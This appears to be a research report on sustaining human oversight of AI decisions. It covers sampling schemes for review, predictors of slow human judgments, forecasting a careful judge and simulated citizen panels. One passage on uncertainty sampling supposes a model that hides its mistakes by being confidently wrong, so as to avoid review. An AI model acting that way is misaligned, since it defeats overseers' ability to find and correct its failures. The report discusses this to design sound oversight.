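Sampling heavily from doubtful cases finds 72 times as many failures as the random draw but gives a worse estimate of the total number of failures. An even split finds 40 times as many and also gives a better estimate.

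Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, treat the general problem. Their estimate of an average starts from the predictor's verdict $f_i$ on all *N* cases and corrects it wherever somebody has obtained the true label $Y_i$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + (Y_i - f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the chance of drawing case *i*, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the draw picks it and 0 otherwise. The part of the variance that comes from sampling is proportional to the average of

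$$(Y_i - f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

which explodes if the predictor is badly wrong about a case that had almost no chance of selection. The best rule draws cases in proportion to the predictor's typical error on them (the square root of the expected squared error). In the example this makes a doubtful case about 20 times as likely to come up as a confident one, which is the 17 / 83 split in the table.

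But nobody knows the typical errors in advance, and a predictor's confidence is a poor guide to them. Li and colleagues tried three text-labeling tasks, including spotting misinformation in headlines, and sampled cases according to GPT-4o's stated uncertainty. Overconfident scores gave some cases a tiny chance of selection, which often made the estimates very imprecise. On survey data about approval of Joe Biden's political messaging, uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling when the predictor had little training data. Li and colleagues therefore mix the two rules, relying more on random sampling when early labels show that the uncertainty scores are unreliable. In their tests, the mixture was essentially never worse than either rule alone and was sometimes much better.

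The weights are less useful for training the predictor than for measuring its error. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) compared training with and without weights. Weighting gave a clearly better model for linear regression, which fits a straight line and so cannot fit every case closely. For small neural networks that classified images, it made no difference or did slight harm. A neural network fits its training cases too closely, which makes its error look too low, while a sample full of hard cases makes the error look too high, and the two biases partly cancel. Farquhar and colleagues still recommend weights for evaluating a finished model of either kind. A developer with a neural predictor could therefore train on the doubtful cases unweighted and use weights to estimate the error, though results from image networks of 80,000 parameters are limited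 evidence about language models.

Every case also needs some chance of selection. If the overseers in the example judged only doubtful cases, they would never see the 2,000 confident failures, and weighting can't make up for cases that had no chance of being selected. As a simple fix, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random with some small probability and otherwise following whatever rule the developer prefers.

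Uncertainty sampling also weakens the guarantee that made the random draw attractive, because the cases a person reviews depend on the predictor's confidence. If a model is confidently wrong, like the one with the bonus for bad outputs, people are less likely to review its mistakes. A model trying to avoid review could hide its mistakes this way on purpose. The gains in training may be small anyway. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost none for language models of up to 7 billion parameters. It seems sensible to keep a good part of the budget, perhaps half, for a random draw that the model can't influence, and to use the rest on doubtful cases.

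### Why the rate should not reach zero

Christiano gives two reasons to keep consulting people however good the predictor becomes. One is that people need practice, since a person who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. He considers this a very weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One person could look after a warehouse of thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day, or even a few a month.

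The other reason is that the predictor needs data, though a strong predictor needs less. Anyone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker will object to a plan that involves dropping them, even without having seen a box dropped. When a predictor does need human judgments, many similar systems can share them, which reduces the human effort needed per system.

Both reasons, like Hoeffding's inequality, require a certain number of judgments rather than a certain share of decisions. If the example system grew to a billion decisions a day, the same 25 people could stay in practice on 100 cases a day, and the predictor would still receive 36,500 new labels a year. But if one decision in 1,000 were still bad, reviewers would see only one in every 10 million failures.

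## Training a predictor on few slow and many fast judgments

The predictor has 36,500 slow labels a year to learn from, and its predictions have to cover everything the system decides. Fast judgments are much cheaper to collect. Evans and colleagues ran the one project that mainly studied whether a model can learn to predict slow judgments from a few slow examples and many fast ones.

### What a fast judgment tells the predictor

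On many questions, a person's quick guess is already somewhat accurate and improves gradually with time, unlike in a long calculation, where a person may have no idea of the answer halfway through. The quick guess also comes in the same form as the considered answer, such as a rating or a probability, so a model can learn from both.

People's fast and slow answers are nearly the same on very easy questions, which they get right immediately, and on very hard ones, where they say 50% after 30 seconds and still say 50% after ten minutes. If a model can learn to recognize these questions, fast judgments can replace slow ones on them in a small fraction of the time.

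Evans illustrated the idea in his 2017 slides with a person called Alice, who estimates the probability that each of four political claims is true.

| Claim | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | After long research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut the Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
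| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alice's 20-second answer is enough for the last claim. On the other three, she starts at 50% and ends at 0%, 100% and 20%. A fast answer of 50% means that Alice doesn't know yet, so the predictor needs other information to predict her final answer.

Fast judgments can help during training, as extra labels, and when the model runs, if somebody gives a quick reaction to each new case. The second use is practical only where people already produce quick reactions, such as clicks and likes, because collecting one for each of 10 million decisions would take far more than the day's 200 hours. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, suggests using fast judgments in training either as noisy labels or as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps the model from fitting its few slow labels too closely.

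### The 2018 experiment

Evans and colleagues write *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the probability that user *u* gives on question *q* at time *t*, where *t* is 0 for a fast judgment, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one. The predictor's guess is $\hat h$. Its score is the mean squared error over *T*, the question–user pairs in the test set:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,u)\in T}\left[h(q,u,2)-\hat h(q,u,2)\right]^2$$

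The training data include all three kinds of judgment, but only slow judgments count toward the score. The target is the user's judgment, whether or not it is correct.

The project had two tasks. In Fermi estimation, users judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and could not look anything up. In the other task, they judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true, and could use a search engine. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, supplied the correct answers.

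Users had 15 seconds to give a first answer to a Fermi question, then 60 more to revise it, then another 180. For political statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Users could stop early, so a "slow" judgment took at most about four minutes for a Fermi question and eight for a political statement.

Evans and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media. They had used paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in an earlier pilot, but struggled to find a payment scheme that discouraged both answering 50% to everything and looking up the Fermi answers. The Fermi data contains 18,577 judgments by 619 users on 2,379 questions, and the political data contains 7,974 judgments by 594 users on 1,769 statements. The median user answered five questions in each task. Since a third of the judgments were slow, each Fermi question received about 2.6 slow answers on average and each political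 statement about 1.5.

Every fast judgment in the data was paired with a slow one, so Evans and colleagues made slow labels scarce by hiding most of them from the training set. Light masking left 10% of the slow labels, while heavy masking left 3%, which is at most about 190 slow answers for Fermi and 80 for the political statements.

Most of the methods they tried were forms of collaborative filtering, which recommender systems use to predict a person's rating of a film from other people's ratings. The nearest-neighbors method bases its predictions on the most similar cases, and SVD (singular value decomposition) represents users and questions by a few hidden factors. Two neural networks also learned a representation of each user and question. Hierarchical regression, a simpler method, pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a trend over time, without using who had answered or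 what the question said.

| Method | Political: all slow labels | 10% | 3% | Fermi: all slow labels | 10% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
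| Neural network, linear in time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

Evans and colleagues compared these methods with three baselines, whose errors were the same however many slow labels they hid.

| Baseline | Political | Fermi |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.112 | 0.111 |

Hiding 97% of the slow labels raised hierarchical regression's error by about 3% on the political statements and 16% on the Fermi questions. Even with every label, its typical error on a political statement was 35 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%, so there was little improvement to lose. Hiding the labels removed about 30% of the improvement over that baseline on the political statements and 40% on the Fermi questions.

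The clairvoyant model shows why. It is given the true answers and predicts that every user will give them with full confidence, so its error is the average squared gap between the users' slow answers and the truth, which is also the users' own score. On the political statements, users scored 0.242 after up to eight minutes with a search engine, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

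This is partly because squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In the pilot, the average of people's quickest answers was on the right side of 50% for 56% of the political statements, compared with 65% for the average of their slowest answers. Squared error still tended to get worse with time, because confidence grew faster than accuracy. On Fermi questions, the share on the right side rose from 59% to 79%, and squared error improved.

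The experiment also had no run with the same few slow labels and no fast ones, so it doesn't show how much the fast judgments helped keep the rise in error small. The best methods relied on other people's answers to the same question, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such models can't handle a question nobody has answered yet. Most of the 10 million decisions in the running example would have no human answer, fast or slow.

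### What went wrong

Evans and colleagues considered their own data a poor test of the idea, and described the faults so that others could avoid them.

Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They recommend a task that needs more thought and research, and in which a little more work reliably gives a slightly better answer. Otherwise people stop early, as they did in the pilot, where few participants used all their time.

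The researchers had also hoped that the models would learn who was good at what, such as that one user knew science and another knew sport. To check whether users differed in ability, they ranked users on a random half of their answers and looked at how the same users did on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. This is not surprising, since the median user answered five questions, and it left collaborative filtering with little to learn from.

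More data per person might have fixed this. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained and evaluated a language model on 288,307 people's records, and it predicted individuals' behavior up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose models. Models seem able to learn differences between people, though predicting a particular overseer's careful judgment is harder.

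The questions varied a lot in difficulty, and a model that could judge difficulty from a question's text would have had an advantage, but no model learned to do this from fewer than 2,500 questions per task. Evans and colleagues found it difficult to train language models on so little data without overfitting, or memorizing the training cases. They suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast answers, or choosing a task where a model pretrained on other text would be useful.

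### What pretrained language models change

The second suggestion is now the normal way to build a predictor. Developers start from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so they no longer need the labels to teach it what a stimulus package is or how heavy whales are, only what the evaluators are looking for.

Training a predictor can take very few labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) found that ten correctly labeled examples brought GPT-4o-mini to 92% accuracy on a binary version of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. With a smaller model, training on many cheap labels and then a few good ones beat using either kind alone over a middle range of budgets. The cheap labels came from a weak AI model, not from fast human judgments.

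Several recent experiments use PolitiFact's verdicts, as the 2018 project did. These verdicts are slow judgments by professionals, so the experiments come close to the original question. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) tested small models on LIAR, a collection of statements rated by PolitiFact. With an ordinary prompt, the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was right 52% of the time, which is about chance, and the four-billion-parameter version 57%. A method that works on the models' internal activations (the numbers they compute on the way to an answer) raised these figures to 75% and 79%. Much of the knowledge was already in the models, but the ordinary prompt did not elicit it.

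Larger models also struggle when the verdict is finer than true or false. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims, using PolitiFact's six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire." The score was macro-F1, averaged over the six verdicts, with a maximum of 1. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which rarely cited any source. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model scored 0.90.

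That 0.90 mostly measures how well the models copy a published verdict, which is a different skill from predicting one. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search almost always found the right article. GPT-4o's web search also linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, so some of its gain came from looking up the label. A video lecture that nobody has checked has no such article. Today's models would probably do better from memory than the ones tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, but they would still need to predict the verdict for an unchecked lecture.

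A newer model puts the verdicts in the right order without any training on them. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini rated how misleading each claim was, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92 for claims that PolitiFact had called false, 0.87 for mostly false, 0.76 for mostly true and 0.66 for true. Anyone who took these ratings at face value would treat most true claims as misleading. A few hundred slow judgments could correct the scale but not remove the overlap between the groups. The full-sized GPT-5.4 separated true from false better, but the researchers used the small one because it was cheaper.

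Pretraining therefore supplies the missing knowledge, the fault that Evans and colleagues could do least about in 2018. Their clairvoyant mean gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge helps. This model is told whether a statement is true and predicts the average answer that people give to true or false statements. On the political statements its error was 0.112, lower than that of every real method. But that is only 18% below the error of always predicting 50%, because people's slow answers, given after six minutes, varied so much that even a predictor with all the facts can predict them poorly.

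### A verdict, a probability or a reason

Evans and colleagues also blamed the form of the answers. Users chose among 20 probabilities, and most of their answers were either near-certain or close to 50%. A choice among 20 options conveys at most 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20), and a two-way verdict conveys at most one. If an overseer spends two hours on a case and records only "good" or "bad," the predictor gets at most one bit from that work.

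A verdict is still the easiest thing to collect and check. When it is a choice between two answers, it leaves out how much better the winner was, which matters to a system that weighs a small gain against a rare disaster. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this from response times, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one person. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched the standard method with 61–83% as many comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times are essentially free to collect. The signal suits fast judgments better than slow ones, because the length of a two-hour evaluation probably depends more on how hard the sources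 were to find than on the strength of the preference.

A single predicted probability can hide disagreement among judges. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average answer. If half of a panel would say 10% and the other half 90%, the best prediction is 50%, which nobody on the panel believes and which is the same prediction as if everyone were unsure and said 50%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, a model should learn the whole spread of their answers.

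Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, tested this on images of digits, each labeled by about six people. They trained one set of small networks on the spread of labels and another on the majority label from the same people, to separate the benefit of the spread from that of correcting wrong labels. Learning the spread improved accuracy slightly, but mainly it made the networks' probabilities match people's uncertainty better on difficult images. Labeling digits is very different from evaluating lectures, and collecting several slow judgments per case would greatly reduce the number of cases. Six two-hour evaluations per case would cut the 100 cases a day to 16.

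The developer could ask the model for its own uncertainty, but models are bad at this too. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) had language models answer Fermi-style questions with ranges meant to contain the truth 95% of the time, and the ranges contained it much less often. The paper corrects the ranges with conformal prediction, which adjusts them according to how often they miss on questions with known answers. The randomly drawn slow judgments could serve as the known answers.

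A written reason conveys the most, and work in 2026 has concentrated on it. Many reward models now write a critique of two answers before choosing one, and developers usually train them only on whether the choice was right. With two options, a model will often be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from strong models. This was very rare in mathematics, where there are so many wrong answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two critiques that would earn the same reward under such training, because both chose the better answer. One had found the conversion error in the worse answer, while the other had accepted the faulty figure as correct and preferred the better answer mainly for its presentation.

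*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) split human explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them a model also gave. The best of 19 models recovered about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's share of human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, the human expert objected that an advertisement exceeded its 100-character limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini missed both faults and praised the other advertisement's emoji. When the researchers rewarded a model only for a correct choice backed by the right reasons, the share of human reasons it recovered rose from 25% to 37%. Its choices were also better than with training on the verdict alone, by 3 and 7 points on two benchmarks.

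Human explanations are scarce, so the 2018 problem of a few rich labels and many poor ones comes back in a new form. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a verdict. From the critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and it then wrote such lists for the other 48,000 too. If a critique covers *m* points correctly, omits *u* and gets *e* wrong, its score is

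$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

Two points right, one missing and one wrong give a score of 4/7, or 0.57. The reward model received this score as a bonus only when its verdict was correct. On all seven benchmarks, it did better than the same model trained on verdicts alone, and it did not need the helper after training.

Writing out reasons doesn't always improve a judgment. *LitBench* (2025) found that models judged creative writing less accurately when they wrote out their reasoning first. The best model that only gave a score agreed with people 78% of the time, slightly more than the best model that wrote explanations. It may be hard to put into words why one poem is better than another. Reasons seem to help most when they break down into points that can be checked. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and AI graders decided whether answers to professional questions met listed criteria. The AI grader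 o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60 against 0.59.

An overseer who has spent two hours judging a lecture can write down the points that decided the verdict in a few minutes. Evans and colleagues similarly proposed, at the end of their study, recording people's reasoning or web searches along with their final answers. The predictor can learn from these notes even if it outputs only a score, which matters when it has to make 100 million predictions a day.

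## Forecasters and language models tested against human deliberation

Evans and colleagues had little to predict, because their users' slow verdicts on political statements were hardly better than guesses. Later experiments tested prediction more fairly. In one, forecasters' predictions came close to the conclusions of a researcher known for careful work. In others, language models played citizens, and the experimenters compared the models' changes of opinion with those of real people who had studied and discussed the same questions. The models mostly did worse than simply assuming that opinions would not change.

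### Forecasting a trusted judge

*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) describes a version of the scheme in which the predictors are people. In its example, Samantha reviews research papers thoroughly and many people trust her scores, but she can't read everything. Each month, other people forecast her scores for 100 papers. She then reviews 10 of them, chosen at random, and readers rely on the forecasts for the other 90. If she used to spend four hours on each of the 100 papers, she can now spend 40 hours on each of the 10 without increasing her total time. Gooen hoped that with enough human forecasts, developers could train machine-learning models to forecast too.

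*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* is the organizers' report on a later experiment of this kind, run on Foretold, an online forecasting platform. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks," blog posts that check a book's claims. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe. One was that British law had favored industrialization more than continental law did.

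The researcher spent three minutes per claim on a first guess. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and posted their sources and reasoning. She then researched eight of the ten claims, chosen at random, in six hours. Her answers were probability distributions over where she expected her belief to settle if she looked into the claim again later, so they were partly forecasts themselves.

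Forecasters earned a base fee plus a bonus for improving on the group's combined forecast. They could earn a bonus only on claims that Van Nostrand judged, because the others had no answer to score a forecast against. If the organizers had announced the eight claims in advance, work on the other two would have earned no bonus. Since nobody knew which claims would be drawn, each had the same chance of earning a bonus, and forecasters had a reason to work on all of them. Claims that Van Nostrand had rated as more important counted for more.

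Forecasters can still have enough incentive when the researcher judges only a small share of the claims, but the bonuses have to grow. Suppose a good forecast on a judged claim earns $10. If she judges 10 of 100 claims at random, careful work on any one claim earns $1 on average, which may not be worth anyone's time. Restoring the average to $10 takes a bonus of $100 per judged claim. A forecaster who does well on all ten then earns $1,000, the same as if the researcher had judged all 100 claims at $10 each, so judging fewer claims saves her time but doesn't reduce the prize money.

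Gooen also considered letting the judge pick the most questionable forecasts to check. He noted that forecasters might then concentrate on the ones they expected her to pick.

### What the forecasters achieved

The organizers used a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual result, so a perfect score is 0. The average forecast of 19 people, recruited mostly through a mailing list for forecasting enthusiasts, scored about −0.5. Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses scored about −4, as did a group of paid crowdworkers. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who gives a 70% probability to an event that happens scores about −0.5, and one who gives it 6% scores about −4. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the actual forecasts were whole probability distributions.

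Part of this improvement probably came from caution. A logarithmic score penalizes a narrow forecast that misses, and the organizers suspected that much of the forecasters' value came from widening Van Nostrand's early estimates.

A second measure removes some of this effect. The organizers treated the average of Van Nostrand's final distribution as the truth and measured how much probability each forecast gave it. They then compared the forecasters' improvement over her first guess with the improvement from her own research. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports a benefit-cost ratio of about 73% for the recruited group. An answer from the forecasters cost about 120% as much as asking her directly, so they provided about 87% of the benefit of her research.

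This 87% is close to a measurement of retained gain, with a three-minute shallow evaluation and a 45-minute deep one. But the standard of truth was Van Nostrand's own answer, so the figure measures how well the forecasters anticipated her, and anyone who shared her mistakes would have scored well. The crowdworkers' benefit was negative, so their forecasts were worse than her first guesses.

The forecasters saved her time but no money, at 120% of the cost even without counting the organizers' own hours. A cheaper arrangement may be possible, since the first two forecasts on each question provided most of the recruited group's value. But the first forecaster on most questions was also one of the best, and later forecasters could see the group's current answer and may have followed it. The experiment shows that outsiders can anticipate a careful judge, but it doesn't amortize the cost, because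 human forecasters charge for every new claim.

The evidence is also thin, since it covers only eight claims from one book. The organizers called the project an exploration and made several decisions as they went along. They added the crowdworkers after the main experiment had ended. The crowdworkers weren't told that Van Nostrand would be the judge, and the recruited group put in more effort, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence about who makes a good forecaster.

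The only judge, Van Nostrand, had published many reviews that forecasters could study. To check her consistency, she spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and rated them again. The organizers found her highly consistent, but that doesn't show that her ratings were correct. For later rounds, they considered using several judges and asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of the judges' ratings. A forecaster who predicts a judge accurately and still disagrees may know something the judge doesn't.

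Her access to the forecasters' comments is a bigger problem. Before judging, she read their sources and arguments, with the probabilities and opinions removed. On the claim about British law, for example, the organizers deleted a forecaster's remark that it was probably true but left in the supporting point that the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed arbitrary power. The forecasters could influence her verdicts through the evidence they chose, so some of the agreement may have been self-fulfilling. She could have judged half of the claims without seeing any comments, and a lower score on that half would have revealed this influence. But the comparison would have been very rough, with only four claims in each half.

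### Deliberative polls

Some decisions depend on what people would want after thinking a question over, and deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, are an established way to find out. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for small-group discussions and questions to competing experts, and then repeat the survey. The first survey records something close to fast judgments and the second records slow judgments from the same people, so researchers can use the two to test a predictor.

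*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) combines before-and-after results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, covering 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. After deliberation, the spread of answers (the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10) was 0.13 lower, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 0.31 points smaller.

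They then had 4,088 other people talk to one of six AI models for about ten minutes. Some discussed the same proposals, while a control group discussed travel. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, and the travel conversations had no such effect. The spread of opinions rose by about 0.1, though not clearly more than in the control group, and the partisan gap stayed the same.

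A ten-minute chat is much cheaper than a deliberative poll, so it might provide judgments of intermediate depth. Hewitt and colleagues found that the two sets of shifts are related (p = 0.01 and 0.02), but p-values don't measure how closely one predicts the other.

Average shifts also leave out how individual participants moved. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzes three large deliberative polls and finds that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all moving the same way. If half of a panel moves up a point and the other half moves down a point, the average doesn't change, so a model that predicted no change would match the average exactly but be wrong about every participant.

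### Leike's simulated citizen panels

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wanted to use deliberation of this kind to settle how AI systems should behave when people's values conflict, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) estimated that a reasonably representative citizen panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Panels could write general rules for an AI system, but they couldn't judge millions of individual cases.

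He proposed four steps:

1. Collect questions that turn on values, chosen for variety, difficulty and how much they would teach a model.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions with AI assistants and with one another, and record the discussions and decisions. Each person also writes a page or two about their upbringing, politics and firm moral views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
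4. For a new question, run a discussion among copies of the model with different backgrounds, then combine their conclusions by compromise or by a vote.

In this report's terms, the panel is the overseer, its decision is the deliberated judgment, and the model that imitates the panel is the predictor. Leike calculated that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap model at the time, could simulate tens of hours of deliberation for a dollar. He imagined a button beside each chatbot answer that would let a user object and start a simulated panel, whose discussion the user could read and join.

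He also suggested three ways to measure success. Prediction error on the recorded text is the easiest to compute, but it mostly reflects word choice. Participants could rate how well the model represents them, which tests whether they feel represented. He most valued checking whether a simulated panel reaches the same decision as a real one, but this is the most expensive measure because it requires real panels.

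Leike listed the difficulty of simulating how people change their minds among the proposal's drawbacks. Deliberative polls let researchers test exactly this.

### Language models asked to change their minds

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used *America in One Room*, a 2019 poll of 526 American voters. They gave GPT-5.1 each participant's profile, which listed party and 12 other facts such as age, income and state, and prompted it to answer 72 survey questions as that person. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the balanced briefing and had it answer again. They ran the same test on four other models with 20 of the questions, using only 100 profiles for three of those models.

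The differences were clearest on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether they think clearly. Real participants became slightly less hostile after deliberating. In the table, a negative shift means less hostility, and the miss is the distance from the human shift.

| | Shift, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
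| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| Assuming no change | 0 | 0.21 |

Gemini, Claude and Llama simulated shifts in the right direction, but five to seven times as large as the human shift. These multiples are rough because the human shift could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.09 to −0.33. GPT-5.1 simulated a shift in the opposite direction, with Democrats, Republicans and independents all growing more hostile. DeepSeek simulated almost no change and so came closest to the human result, but none of the five models did better than assuming that nobody changes.

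Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Both models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, now became 0.75 points less hostile. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility, which seems right. But the unrelated articles also moved the simulated voters more than three times as far as a briefing and a full deliberative event moved real ones. For Gemini, the articles produced over half the shift that the briefing had, so the before-and-after difference in these simulations may largely reflect the extra text in the prompt.

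In another test, the five questions named a party instead of referring only to "those people." GPT-5.1 still became more hostile toward the other party (+0.24) but much less hostile toward its own (−1.09). Gemini became less hostile toward the other party (−0.34) and more hostile toward its own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab think the models fall back on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from associations learned in training by looking at behavior alone.

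None of the remedies they tried fixed both the direction and the size of the shifts. A simulated discussion cut the share of questions on which GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way from 80% to 20%, but it increased Gemini's shifts from 6.5 to 18 times the size of the human ones. Wali and Tayyab suggest running a small real poll first and scaling a model's shifts to match. Dividing Gemini's shifts by 6.5 would give the right average, but it would turn the pasta result into a predicted shift of −0.12, more than half the real effect of deliberating.

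The human and simulated treatments differed because the people spent time with one another and with experts, while the main test gave the models only the briefing. Newer models have since been released.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is the closest trial of Leike's idea because it tested newer models and included discussion. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records, each with an age, sex, province, occupation and party. They read summaries of both sides' arguments, then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table gives the share in favor of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

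| Stage | Real panel | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 70% | 89% | 29–89% |
| After the information | 59% | 63% | 61% | 34–63% |
| After the discussion | 59% | 45% | 43% | 31–49% |

The real panel ended within about two points of where it began. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, although every model, when asked directly, correctly identified the real panel's recommendation to resume it. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one did not improve the simulations.

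Jang and colleagues also ran the discussions as monologues, in which each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier statements. The final shares differed from those after discussion by at most nine points, so much of the movement did not depend on hearing anyone else. In another test, each simulated citizen read an argument against its own position. The same argument changed fewer minds when the prompt attributed it to another participant than when it gave no source. When the prompt presented it as the citizen's own earlier statement, 81–93% switched sides.

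Real participants seem to respond to one another more. In the polls *Beyond Polarization* covers, the support people expressed for a position during discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when they gave good reasons. This correlation doesn't prove that the arguments caused the changes.

The simulated final shares did come closer to the panel's when Jang and colleagues told each simulated citizen which side its real counterpart had taken at the start, mostly because the models kept to that side. People's fast judgments predicted the panel's final result better than anything the models worked out from the profile and the briefing, partly because average opinion barely moved in this poll. On a question where deliberation changes many people's minds, copying their first answers would fail.

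These results are discouraging for simulated panels, but they don't settle whether Leike's proposal would work. Wali and Tayyab, and Jang and colleagues, prompted general-purpose models with a few facts about each person. Neither group tried Leike's third step, which would train the model on recordings of real deliberation, with a page or two of background for each participant. Training on real before-and-after opinions could plausibly correct the size of the predicted shifts, just as a few slow labels can correct a predictor whose scale is off. It is less clear whether this training would teach a model which people change their minds and why.

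### Objections on legitimacy

Leike named legitimacy as a major weakness of his proposal. The people affected by a decision don't take part in it, and most of them don't understand the technology used to make it. A real panel is attractive partly because anyone might be selected for it. If a simulated panel makes a bad decision, engineers can read the discussion and retrain the model, but no person made the decision, so no one can be held accountable for it. Leike said that people should always take part in important decisions, and he offered the simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest. Technology companies currently make most of those smaller decisions on their own, so a simulated panel only has to improve on a content policy written by company staff.

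His main answer to the distrust is that anyone could read the discussions and check whether their view came up. Jang and colleagues' results undermine this. AI judges rated the simulated discussions as respectful and increasingly responsive, but they rated the sealed monologues at least as highly on justification, respect and concern for the common good. A reader could find a transcript convincing even if the simulated panel had reached a decision that real people would have rejected.

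Only comparison with real panels can reveal that, and Leike calls for continual checks against real people. At $200,000 a panel, $10 million buys 50 comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 randomly chosen comparisons let us estimate how often the simulation agrees with real panels only to within about 19 percentage points. That might be precise enough for the tone of a chatbot's jokes, but it is far too imprecise for deciding which medicines to approve, one of the harder questions Leike expects AI systems to face.

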